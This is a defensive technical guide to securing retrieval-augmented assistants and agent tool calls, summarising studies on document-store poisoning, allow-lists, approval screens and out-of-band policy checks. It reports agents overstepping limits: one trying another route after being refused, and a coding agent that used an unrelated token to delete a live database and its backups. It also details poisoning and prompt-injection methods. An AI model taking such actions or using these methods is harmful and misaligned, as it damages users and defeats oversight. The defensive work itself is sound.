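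Many people can usually write to a retrieval store. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists public web pages, uploaded files, company wikis and third-party material as sources of stored content. Researchers have studied attacks on the store much more than defences of it. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 begin by planting or altering stored content. Only four of the 56 defence studies focus on protecting the store or tracing bad answers back to it.

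Early experiments planted several texts for each question. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack, used five and succeeded 97% of the time on one standard set of questions. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that HijackRAG later succeeded with a single document. The paper's own attack plants rules that rank highly for many different requests, so it doesn't need to target a particular question, but the store it used held only 60 rules.

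More recent studies confirm that a single planted document can reach the top search results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, took a collection of 5,183 scientific papers and added documents that repeated the question being asked. For each of the 300 questions, a single planted document reached the top ten results of a search that combined keywords and meaning. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording. When five planted documents contained only two randomly chosen words from a longer question, at least one reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and with four words the figure was 89.5%. A shop's customers ask "How long do I have to return a blender?" in much the same words, so an attacker can guess most of them.

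To succeed, a planted document must both reach the model and change its answer. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one document per question and got the chosen wrong answer 57.5% of the time in a collection of 361,000 passages and 54.8% in one of 8.8 million. The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted text competes only with the few documents on the same subject.

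The strongest attack also depends on the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested passages of at most 100 words on eight models, and no attack was the strongest on all of them. The passage they designed states the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly wrong. For the shop, it might say that the 30-day limit ended in March but many customers still believe in it.

Some of the older attack success rates are probably too high for real systems. Experiments often retrieve whole documents, whereas most products split them into chunks and use a second model to rerank the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that with small chunks, the best chunk from three earlier attacks kept only about a third of the original document's similarity to the question. Their own attack, designed for chunking, kept 81%. Chunking may not protect the shop much, since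 a support ticket is often short enough to fit in one chunk.

### What the defences achieved

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences, including its own, against a mixture of three attacks. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that require combining facts. The search returned five passages, so five planted documents could fill the whole context.

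| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded, one planted document | Attacks that succeeded, five planted documents | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 88% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately and combines the results | 22% | 84% | 43% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain which passages support the answer | 17% | 60% | 22% |
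| Astute RAG | Compares the passages with what the model already knows | 11% | 44% | 63% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of very similar passages, then compares the rest with the model's knowledge | 12% | 21% | 57% |
| ShieldRAG | Answers from each passage separately, searches again for evidence on each answer, and adds the model's knowledge | 9% | 14% | 63% |

The best three defences all rely partly on what the model learned in training. That works for general-knowledge questions like these, 56% of which the model answered correctly without any documents. But its training won't cover one shop's returns period, so the same defences would probably do worse on questions about it. Methods that compare or combine passages also need enough legitimate passages, and a shop may have only one page on returns alongside any number of tickets.

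Attackers can adapt to these defences, with mixed results. When Wei and colleagues let an attacker who knew ShieldRAG's filter make up to five rewrites per question, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 25%. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which used 72 poisoned items, three attacks designed to evade the defence did no better than the ordinary attack. However, only one of the three was tested against the layer it was meant to evade.

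A defence can also cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same 100 questions with and without TrustRAG, using one planted text each. They first counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the false claim. By that measure, TrustRAG prevented 20 successes and introduced 20 new ones. They then read all 40 answers and found that 16 of the preventions were genuine but only six of the new successes were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped, though less than the preventions alone suggest. Zhurekbay and colleagues also counted any answer containing the false claim, so their success rates may be somewhat inflated.

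Two simpler defences did badly in the same study. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%. A detector that looked for unusual search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted text but none that used five, probably because no score stands out when all the results are fake.

Filters can also remove legitimate documents. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that repeated nearly all of the question's words. This stopped the crudest attack, but on a collection of health documents it halved the quality of the search results even when there was no attack. In the shop, the filter would probably reject the help page titled "How long do I have to return a blender?" Combining defences is more effective but slow. Qian's combination cut the attack success rate to 25.6% but made the system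 six times slower.

These results favour controlling what enters the store. Few researchers have tested this, so the main evidence for it is that the alternatives performed poorly.

### What to write in the record

The record's isolation boundary entry should name the recipients of each output and explain how the software finds out who they are. It should also list every permitted source. For the support assistant, the list might look like this:

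| Source | Who can write to it | Review before indexing | Store | Which answers may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | Two named members of staff | A colleague approves each change | Staff | Any |
| Product manuals | Suppliers | Staff check each new version | Outside content | How a product works |
| Support tickets | Any customer | None | Outside content | Replies to the same customer |
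| Case summaries | The assistant, using everything it has read | None | Outside content | Replies to the same customer |

Anything missing from the list stays out of the index. If someone later wants to add customer reviews or a supplier's website, they have to change the record first.

**Origin labels.** Each chunk should carry its source, its author and the date of its last change, all taken from the login or the connection rather than the text. Material derived from several documents inherits all their authors:

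writers(summary) = writers(d₁) ∪ writers(d₂) ∪ … ∪ writers(dₙ)

As an answer draws on more sources, fewer people are permitted to read it and more people could have written part of it. A summary that uses even one stranger's ticket therefore counts as outside content. A label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true, and text that an attacker submits through a stolen staff login will carry a staff label.

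The reviewer needs to see the extracted text before it is indexed, because the page on screen may hide white letters on a white background. Edits need the same review, or an attacker could submit a harmless manual and change it the following week. Nobody will read 500 tickets a day, so the record should mark tickets as unreviewed and restrict their use.

In a shared index, planted tickets can push the real policy out of the results. In the experiment by Sung and colleagues, five planted documents cut the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten from 66% to 55%. If tickets are stored separately and the shop's code searches only the staff store for questions about returns, the number of planted tickets makes no difference. The code should choose the store, since someone could manipulate a model into choosing a different one.

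**Removal procedure.** The record should name the person who removes a bad document and set a deadline. The steps could be:

1. Use the log to find which passages were in the context of the bad answer.
2. Block the document from retrieval at once, and keep a copy outside the index as evidence.
3. Delete its chunks and vectors, along with any summaries, cached answers and memories derived from it.
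4. Look for similar texts and other submissions from the same author, because attackers often plant more than one.
5. Find every other answer that used the document, and correct what the shop told those customers.

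## Writing an allow-list for an agent's actions

Some planted text will get past the controls on the document store, so the design record also has to limit what the model can do if it follows that text. The action allow-list does this by blocking every tool call that isn't on it.

An allow-list blocks harmful calls that nobody thought to forbid, though a list of forbidden calls would often be shorter. Suppose a developer connects the refund assistant to a tool that changes customers' addresses. The assistant can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule allowing it, and that person will probably ask why a refund assistant needs to change addresses. A list of forbidden calls would let the assistant use the tool at once.

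Missing information causes a similar problem. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns written company rules into automatic checks. For matters such as user confirmation, the software generally uses conditions rather than prohibitions. If an order's payment status is missing, the rule "refund only if the order is paid" blocks the refund, but "never refund an unpaid order" allows it because nothing shows that the order is unpaid.

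Agents also try other approaches when they are denied permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several permission requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. An allow-list blocks the different approach too, unless a rule permits it, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody foresaw.

### One rule in six steps

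In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) sorts the rules of a working system into six groups. The table adds these groups one at a time to the rule for the shop's refund tool.

| Group | Condition added to the rule | Harmful call that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: which tool | The support assistant may call the refund tool | £3,900 for a £39 blender |
| Arguments: which values | The amount is at most the price paid, and never above £100 | £39 to a stranger's account |
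| Target: which destination | The money goes to the card that paid | The same £39, forty times |
| Quota: how often | One refund per order, and £200 a day in total | A refund requested by another program with an expired access key |
| Identity: who is calling | The caller is the support assistant, with a valid credential | A refund on Ana's order, requested in Ben's chat |
| Authority: on whose behalf | The order belongs to the customer whose login started the request | A refund for a blender that works perfectly well |

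In Shaw's system the target is a web address, network address or file path, but for a payment the relevant destination is the account. The authority rules also cover agents that act for other agents. Shaw's example allows one such handover and requires the call to identify the permission behind it.

No rule can remove the harmful call in the last row, because the software can't verify whether the blender works. The daily limit keeps the loss small, and the remaining loss belongs under residual risk.

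Nearly all the conditions compare the call with something the model didn't supply. The price comes from the order system, the card from the payment record and the customer from the login. If the model could fill in any of these, an attacker could use the planted ticket to control what it writes. Yu and colleagues' software also takes its facts only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's claims.

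### Allow, ask or deny

The service that applies the list is the policy decision point, and it has to run outside the model. Its decision depends on the tool t, the arguments a, the state s and the policy P. The state includes the login, the business records and a count of earlier calls. Each condition in the policy specifies the decision to return if that condition is not met.

D(t, a, s, P) =

- deny, if P doesn't list t or a condition marked "deny" fails
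- ask, if the only conditions that fail are marked "ask"
- allow, if every condition holds

As an example, suppose the shop lets the assistant that drafts Alice's replies to suppliers send mail and pay invoices as well. Its whole policy could be:

| Tool | Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A logged-in member of the purchasing staff started the task | Deny |
| Send mail | Every recipient is a colleague or a supplier contact on file | Deny |
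| Send mail | The message has no attachment | Ask |
| Send mail | The assistant has sent fewer than 20 messages in the past hour | Deny |
| Pay invoice | The account number matches the supplier's record | Deny |
| Pay invoice | The shop hasn't already paid this invoice | Deny |
| Pay invoice | Today's payments to this supplier, including this one, total at most £500 | Ask |
| Pay invoice | Today's payments to all suppliers total at most £5,000 | Deny |

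Alice starts a task, and the assistant proposes three calls:

1. It wants to send Bob, a supplier contact on file, a short reply without an attachment. Every condition holds, so the answer is allow.
2. It wants to pay Bob's company £1,850 at the account on file. Only the £500 condition fails, so the answer is ask.
3. It wants to pay the same £1,850 to a new account number from Bob's latest email. The £500 condition fails, but so does the account condition, and the answer is deny.

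Alice never sees a request for the third call, because she would have only the email to judge it by. If Bob's company really has changed banks, a colleague can phone a number the shop already had and update the record.

The £500 condition applies to the day's total because four payments of £450 would otherwise each pass. The mail conditions don't cover the text of the message, so they wouldn't stop the reply that hid a revenue figure in a date. The limits on retrieval have to prevent that kind of leak.

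*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes agents that check the "deny" rules, then the "allow" rules, and send everything else to a person. This suits a personal assistant whose owner keeps connecting new tools. In a product feature, it would let an attacker send staff requests that the team had never considered.

### A narrower policy for each task

The supplier policy has to cover every invoice that Alice might pay, so it permits far more than any single task needs. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent system that adds narrower policies inside a fixed outer one. In its main example, a user's manager, Jane, forwards an email from a caterer. The user tells the agent to do what the email asks, pay the invoice and let Jane know.

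The administrator has already written the outer policy, called the root policy. It allows mail within the company and to vendor contacts on file, and payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.

Before anything reads the caterer's email, a separate model writes a ceiling for this task: one payment, plus replies to Jane and one vendor contact. It also writes an initial task policy, which lets the agent read Jane's email and reply to her but not pay anyone yet. Ordinary software then checks that each policy fits inside the next:

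calls(initial policy) ⊆ calls(task ceiling) ⊆ calls(root policy)

The model that writes these policies sees only the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, so injected text can't influence them.

Nobody can finish the payment rule in advance, because the vendor's name is in the email. The administrator therefore supplies a template that allows one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record. When the agent looks up the caterer, the software fills in θ from the record. An injected line in the email announcing new bank details can't redirect the payment, because that account number doesn't come from a vendor record. The amount comes from the invoice, so a dishonest caterer could still overcharge up to the $5,000 limit, or a lower limit if the user sets one.

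Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. A second payment passes the root policy but exceeds the ceiling, so the software asks the user. The user can approve that one call or request an amendment, such as permission for further payments to this caterer. The model drafts the amendment from the user's words, the software checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms it. The amendment expires when the task ends.

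The researchers tested Trident on 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to outside content. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 13% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. With Trident, none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and at most 4.8% did if the user approved everything. The agent completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack. A run cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with about 5 cents or less for an undefended agent. The researchers avoided the latest models, which resist many of these attacks without an added defence.

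An earlier policy language, Progent, also checks tool names and arguments without a model. A person can write its rules, or a model can write them for each task and update them as tool results arrive. The Progent paper reports that no attacks succeeded on a standard test when the rules were handwritten. In the Trident experiments, where the model wrote the rules and the test approved every update, 7% to 42% of attacks succeeded because an injection could widen the policy.

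In Yu and colleagues' test on banking tasks, the model-written version cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining successes came from requests like "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient. Developers of competing systems ran both tests, but they agree that the trouble lies in how the rules are made, not in the language, which can express a good rule.

### Turning company rules into checks

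Many companies already have the rules in a staff handbook. NOMOS splits such a document into clauses, has a model translate each clause five times, and keeps the versions that a majority of the attempts agree on. Ordinary software checks the rules for faults before any take effect.

| Fault | Example | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks its own remedy | "Authenticate the user first" also blocks the look-ups that authenticate users | Exempts those look-ups |
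| A rule reaches too far | Checking a flight's status needs the user's approval | Limits the rule to tools that change something |
| A rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | A rule about the recipient covers a tool without one | Removes the rule from that tool |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | The rule requires a login, but no tool can log anyone in | Rejects the rule |
| Two rules contradict each other | One requires an open order and the other a closed one | Flags the conflict, and removes both rules from the tool on loading |

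These faults affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer. After the software also merged duplicates and dropped minority versions, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

When two rules for a tool contradict each other, NOMOS keeps the agent working but leaves the tool without either check. A team should instead block a refund tool until the handbook's owner decides which rule is right. NOMOS also examines rules one at a time, so it misses a deadlock in which each of two rules blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

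Gaps in the handbook are a bigger problem. NOMOS refuses a call only if a rule blocks it, so the agent can call any tool that no clause mentions. Calls therefore need to pass an allow-list before they reach the compiled rules.

A rule can also be enforced exactly as written and still be wrong. A telecom company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. The ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. Any team with logs can run a similar test on handwritten rules.

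In simulated customer service, the share of state-changing calls that broke company policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. A looser reading of one clause about confirmation lowers the airline's starting figure to 36.8%. The airline agent also made far fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, yet it completed tasks more consistently over repeated trials.

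### How much each kind of restriction adds

Shavit (2026) compared restrictions on which tools an agent calls, the arguments it passes and the order of its steps in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. A model read each user's request and the tool catalogue, then wrote a plan listing the necessary tools, any argument values the request determined and any required order. Ordinary software checked logs of an agent's past runs against the plan. The test used 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of office, travel, chat and banking tasks with injected instructions.

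| Restriction | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks with a call flagged or refused | Normal tasks with a call refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with the user's own data free to read | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

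Restricting the tools gave most of the protection. Argument limits more than halved the remaining attacks, but they flagged many more normal calls for review. Also restricting the order of steps cut attacks by another 2.3 points, but almost doubled the share of normal tasks with a refused call.

The improvement in the last row is to let the agent freely read the user's own mail, calendar and files, which didn't increase the number of attacks that reached a harmful step. When Shavit also exempted the tool that fetches web pages, attack success under all three restrictions rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out. The exemption also relies on the user being honest. In the web shop the customer may be the attacker, so reading still needs permission checks.

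These figures probably overstate how much a tool list would help the refund assistant. Shavit's lists were written for one task and averaged about four tools. The refund assistant always needs the refund tool, so it depends more on the argument limits.

The logs came from a 2024 model, and the replay assumes that an agent gives up when the software blocks a call. In a small live trial with a newer model, all 20 attacks failed even without a defence, so the restrictions could not lower the success rate further.

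### What a person must approve, and what they must see

"Ask" makes sense when a call is legitimate only in some cases and a person can tell which. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. A large payment to a known supplier is hard to undo and a mistake could do a lot of damage, so it is worth asking Alice, who can check it against what she ordered. Most £39 refunds don't justify interrupting anyone for approval.

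An approval request that shows only the agent's next step may hide a problem created by an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but approving the request would break the user's instruction by sending the raw rows.

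They showed 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
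| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be chance. The evidence for showing the arguments, the instruction and the history is stronger, although people also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Attacks make up far less than half of the requests real approvers see, which probably makes those approvers less alert.

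For the £1,850 payment, Alice's screen could read:

> Pay £1,850.00 to Bob's company, at the account on file. The invoice arrived by email today, and no purchase order matches it. You asked the assistant to "pay this week's approved invoices".

The software has to build the text Alice approves, using the call and the shop's records. If the model writes it instead, the text may not match the payment.

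*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) draws on European payment rules to set out what else an approval needs. When someone approves an online payment in Europe, the approval code applies to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

Approval for an agent's action can work the same way. The software calculates a short fingerprint of the tool name and all the arguments, and stores it with Alice's decision. Just before the payment runs, it calculates the fingerprint again. If the amount has changed to £1,950, the fingerprints differ and the software refuses the call. Each approval can be used only once and expires after a set time, perhaps ten minutes. In NOMOS, a failed attempt also uses up the approval, so the agent has to ask again before retrying.

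Kodathala and colleagues also want limits on the requests themselves, because an agent could otherwise keep asking until someone gives in. The software should merge duplicate requests, cap the number waiting and lock out an agent after repeated refusals.

### Approval fatigue

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

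In a more worrying experiment, researchers replaced one request in a coding session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less about the damage because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during the session.

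Anthropic's automated reviewer, itself a model, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was announcing that reviewer as the new default, so it had a reason to publish the comparison. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Incident reports also suggest that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave users too little information to judge it.

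Writing rules in advance doesn't help if they only postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133.

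People who had set rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than people who had to approve every action, even though they saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they relaxed because they had already set rules, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

In the Trident results, no attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. If real users are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the attack success rate would be closer to the 4.8% measured when users approved everything. That is still far better than with no defence, and nearly all of the improvement comes from rules that don't depend on anyone's attention.

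Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, though they may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval among existing ways to reduce approval fatigue. Approving a plan shouldn't override the limits on individual calls, because injected text may arrive after approval.

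Software also shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent "allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The design record should estimate how many requests each approver will get in a day. If the estimate is 60, some of the conditions marked "ask" should be changed to "allow" or "deny".

### Permissions that are harmful together

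A policy that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the support assistant may give a courier a customer's street or the dates when the customer is away, but not both. Two messages could each pass the check, and the courier would then know where and when a house is empty. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) saw a live agent exceed a user's consent through a combination of permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked the combination stopped these failures completely, while one that checked whether the steps fitted the task made no measurable difference. The policy's state therefore has to include what the agent has already disclosed.

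Some leaks are invisible even in a complete record of one run. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days, so either offer is permitted, but the choice of day depends on the confidential reason. A reviewer can detect this only by comparing two runs with the same free times and different reasons.

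A check that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably can't catch any leak of this kind. A stricter check could refuse every message sent after the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block ordinary replies. A tool that returns only free days, like the one suggested for Alice, avoids the problem.

Several agents can create the same problem between them. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for three patterns:

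- An agent that can approve an action can also influence the agent that carries it out.
- An agent that needs an approval can influence the agent that grants it.
- Agents that influence each other can together reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Suppose the web shop adds a second agent, which reads case summaries and approves refunds above £100. The support assistant writes those summaries, so a planted ticket can reach the new agent through them. Each agent's allow-list still looks safe on its own, because the support assistant can't approve large refunds and the new agent can't request them.

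A team can look for such combinations with a simplified version of Parisel's procedure:

1. List what each agent can read, write and approve.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If they exchange messages, draw arrows both ways, because a reply can carry instructions too.
3. Follow the arrows, and treat each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach.
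4. Look for the three patterns, and remove a permission or an arrow wherever one appears.
5. Repeat the check when permissions or workflows change.

Parisel keeps large diagrams manageable by dropping links between agents whose actions are close together in the organisation. The distance between two actions is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions, counting the whole company as 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With F at 1.75, a link between finance and engineering in Parisel's example scores 0.22, while a link between two finance teams scores 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 would keep only the first link.

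The score measures organisational distance rather than damage, so it can be low for expensive fraud inside one finance department. A shop with five agents can draw every arrow in its diagram. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one, so nobody knows how many of the combinations it finds would matter in practice. The shop's remedy is simply to have the approving agent read the order and payment records instead of the support assistant's summary.

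## Enforcing the allow-list outside the model

If the web shop put its whole refund policy in the system prompt and told the assistant to obey it, the same model would read the planted ticket and decide whether the ticket's refund breaks the rules. The assistant would usually follow the policy, but text that fooled the model would also bypass the rules.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured how much such a prompt achieves. They gave agents access to imitations of Jira, which tracks software tasks, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. Adding six rules about handling data cut the share of runs in which the final answer repeated a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But many agents still read protected data without repeating it, and such data reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1%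 without the rules. The share of runs in which an agent made a forbidden change fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%.

Using a second model to review each answer helped little, because it received only the text, after the tools had already returned data and made changes. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of runs failed with the reviewer, compared with 61.9% without it.

### Borrowed credentials

An agent's account or access key often gives it much more access than its task requires. The shop's payment key, for example, may allow it to refund any order to any card. Millstone and colleagues point out that a person with broad access normally opens one record and chooses what to copy from it, whereas an agent can read every record it can access. The system behind the tool receives a valid credential in either case.

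In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. No attacker was involved. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent hit a credential error during routine work in a test environment. It searched unrelated files, found an access token and used it to delete the database. PocketOS kept the token for managing web domains, but it gave authority over the whole cloud account. The same call wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

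A token that could only manage domains would have prevented this, so a team should ask each supplier for the narrowest token available. Some suppliers offer only broad tokens, in which case the shop has to keep the token in a separate service and let the agent send requests to that service.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose Ana asks the support assistant where her order is, and a planted ticket misleads the model into requesting every customer's orders. An outside check would handle the call like this:

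1. **Bind the identity.** The shop's software attaches the assistant's identity and Ana's login to the call. The model can't set either of them.
2. **Translate the call.** A component called a connector turns it into terms that the rules use: the action is "list", the resource is "orders", and the arguments ask for all customers.
3. **Decide.** The policy decision point answers allow, ask or deny. The assistant may list orders, so the answer is allow.
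4. **Narrow the request.** The software adds the condition "customer is Ana" and a limit of ten records.
5. **Run it.** The service calls the order system with a key that the agent never sees.
6. **Filter the response.** The software removes any order that isn't Ana's, deletes the card details and masks anything in the delivery notes that looks like a password. Only the rest enters the context.

The last step is necessary because a permitted record can contain a forbidden field. In the Sonnet tests, controls on whole records kept 46.7% of runs free of failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking fields and restricting what agents could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within free text raised it to 100%. However, Millstone and colleagues warn that a pattern won't find every secret in real text.

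The connector can protect only the fields listed in its description of a tool's output. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers, only 234 of which came with a description of their output format. For the others, a team has to write the description itself and update it when the tool changes.

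Narrowing a request to what is allowed works better for reading data than for writing it. If the model generates a request for a £3,900 refund on a £39 blender, the software could reduce the amount to £39, but the shop should refuse the request because it is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### The owner's ceiling

Millstone and colleagues call their version of this design out-of-band policy enforcement. It divides the rules between two authors. The owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and the team that builds an agent writes a second policy that can only take permissions away:

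calls(owner's policy with agent's policy) ⊆ calls(owner's policy)

The credential sets a separate outer limit, so a call can run only if both the policy and the credential allow it. If the owner of the shop's order data withholds card numbers from the credential, the support team can't gain access to them by adding a rule of its own. This resembles Trident's fixed outer policy, except that the inner policy here belongs to an agent rather than a single task.

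The design depends on step 1. If the software loses track of which agent is calling, it can't find that agent's narrower policy, and the agent gets everything the owner allows. The owner can also allow too much.

The test ran each of 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if the answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change went through. Across four models with the same six-rule prompt, adding the outside check cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Giving each family of similar tasks equal weight reduces the improvement to 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. On 20 of the tasks, another model played the attacker and rephrased its requests for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the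 check and 0.9% with it.

With the check in place, the share of tasks that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold for approval, and the agents fulfilled none of them. Those tasks can account for at most 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. The agents fulfilled 71.7% of the tasks in which the check narrowed or filtered something, and 90.0% of the five that it left alone. Five tasks are too few to show how often the check would obstruct ordinary work.

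Many of the completions without the check were also unsafe. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. With equal weighting, the gain was 21.8 points. A model judged usefulness, and the weighted gain was 19.1 points when a second model did the judging.

Some information still leaked by inference. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full check, the answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field. The software hid the addresses but still showed the number of matches, which was two for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh".

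The shop could prevent the second kind of leak by rejecting the model's filters on hidden fields, while still letting its own software filter on those fields. It could also hide small counts. Millstone and colleagues suggest both ideas but did not test them.

The researchers all work for Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company that runs a production version of the system. The trials used a simplified release on simulated services and didn't cover completed human approvals or cumulative limits. In 116 trials, a fault caused the simulated services to mishandle the combined filters, but excluding those trials only reduces the improvement from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The code and transcripts are public, so others can check the analysis.

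### Four places to put the check

An interception point is where software stops a tool call and checks it. Shaw compared four of them in his own system, Oathpost. All four sent calls to the same policy decision point.

| Interception point | What it can see | Test cases it couldn't carry | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's own code | All arguments, but no network destination | None (the baseline) | 39.5 ms |
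| Hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool name and input that the agent reports | 77% | 43.9 ms |
| Web proxy on the agent's network path | The destination and the main fields of the request | 24% | 54.7 ms |
| Gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool name and arguments | 78% | 91.8 ms |

Shaw compared the results from the hook, proxy and gateway with the wrapper's for every case each could handle. The decisions, reasons and audit records matched in all 1,865 comparisons in each run. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since one service made every decision.

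The exceptions were five cases in which the hook never consulted that service, although both the service and the policy it applied were correct. The hook first measured the size of the input, and an unusual but valid argument made that measurement fail.

The third column is a bigger concern for most teams. About three-quarters of the gaps for the hook and the gateway came from how Shaw configured the tests, so these percentages don't measure what the products can do. But the gaps show how a rule can silently stop working. If a call arrived without a destination, Oathpost treated any rule about destinations as "not applicable" and let the call through, even when the rule was an allow-list. In the shop, a gateway might pass on the order number and amount of a refund but not the account. The rule that refunds must go to the card used for payment would then be skipped. As with a missing payment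 status, the software should refuse the call.

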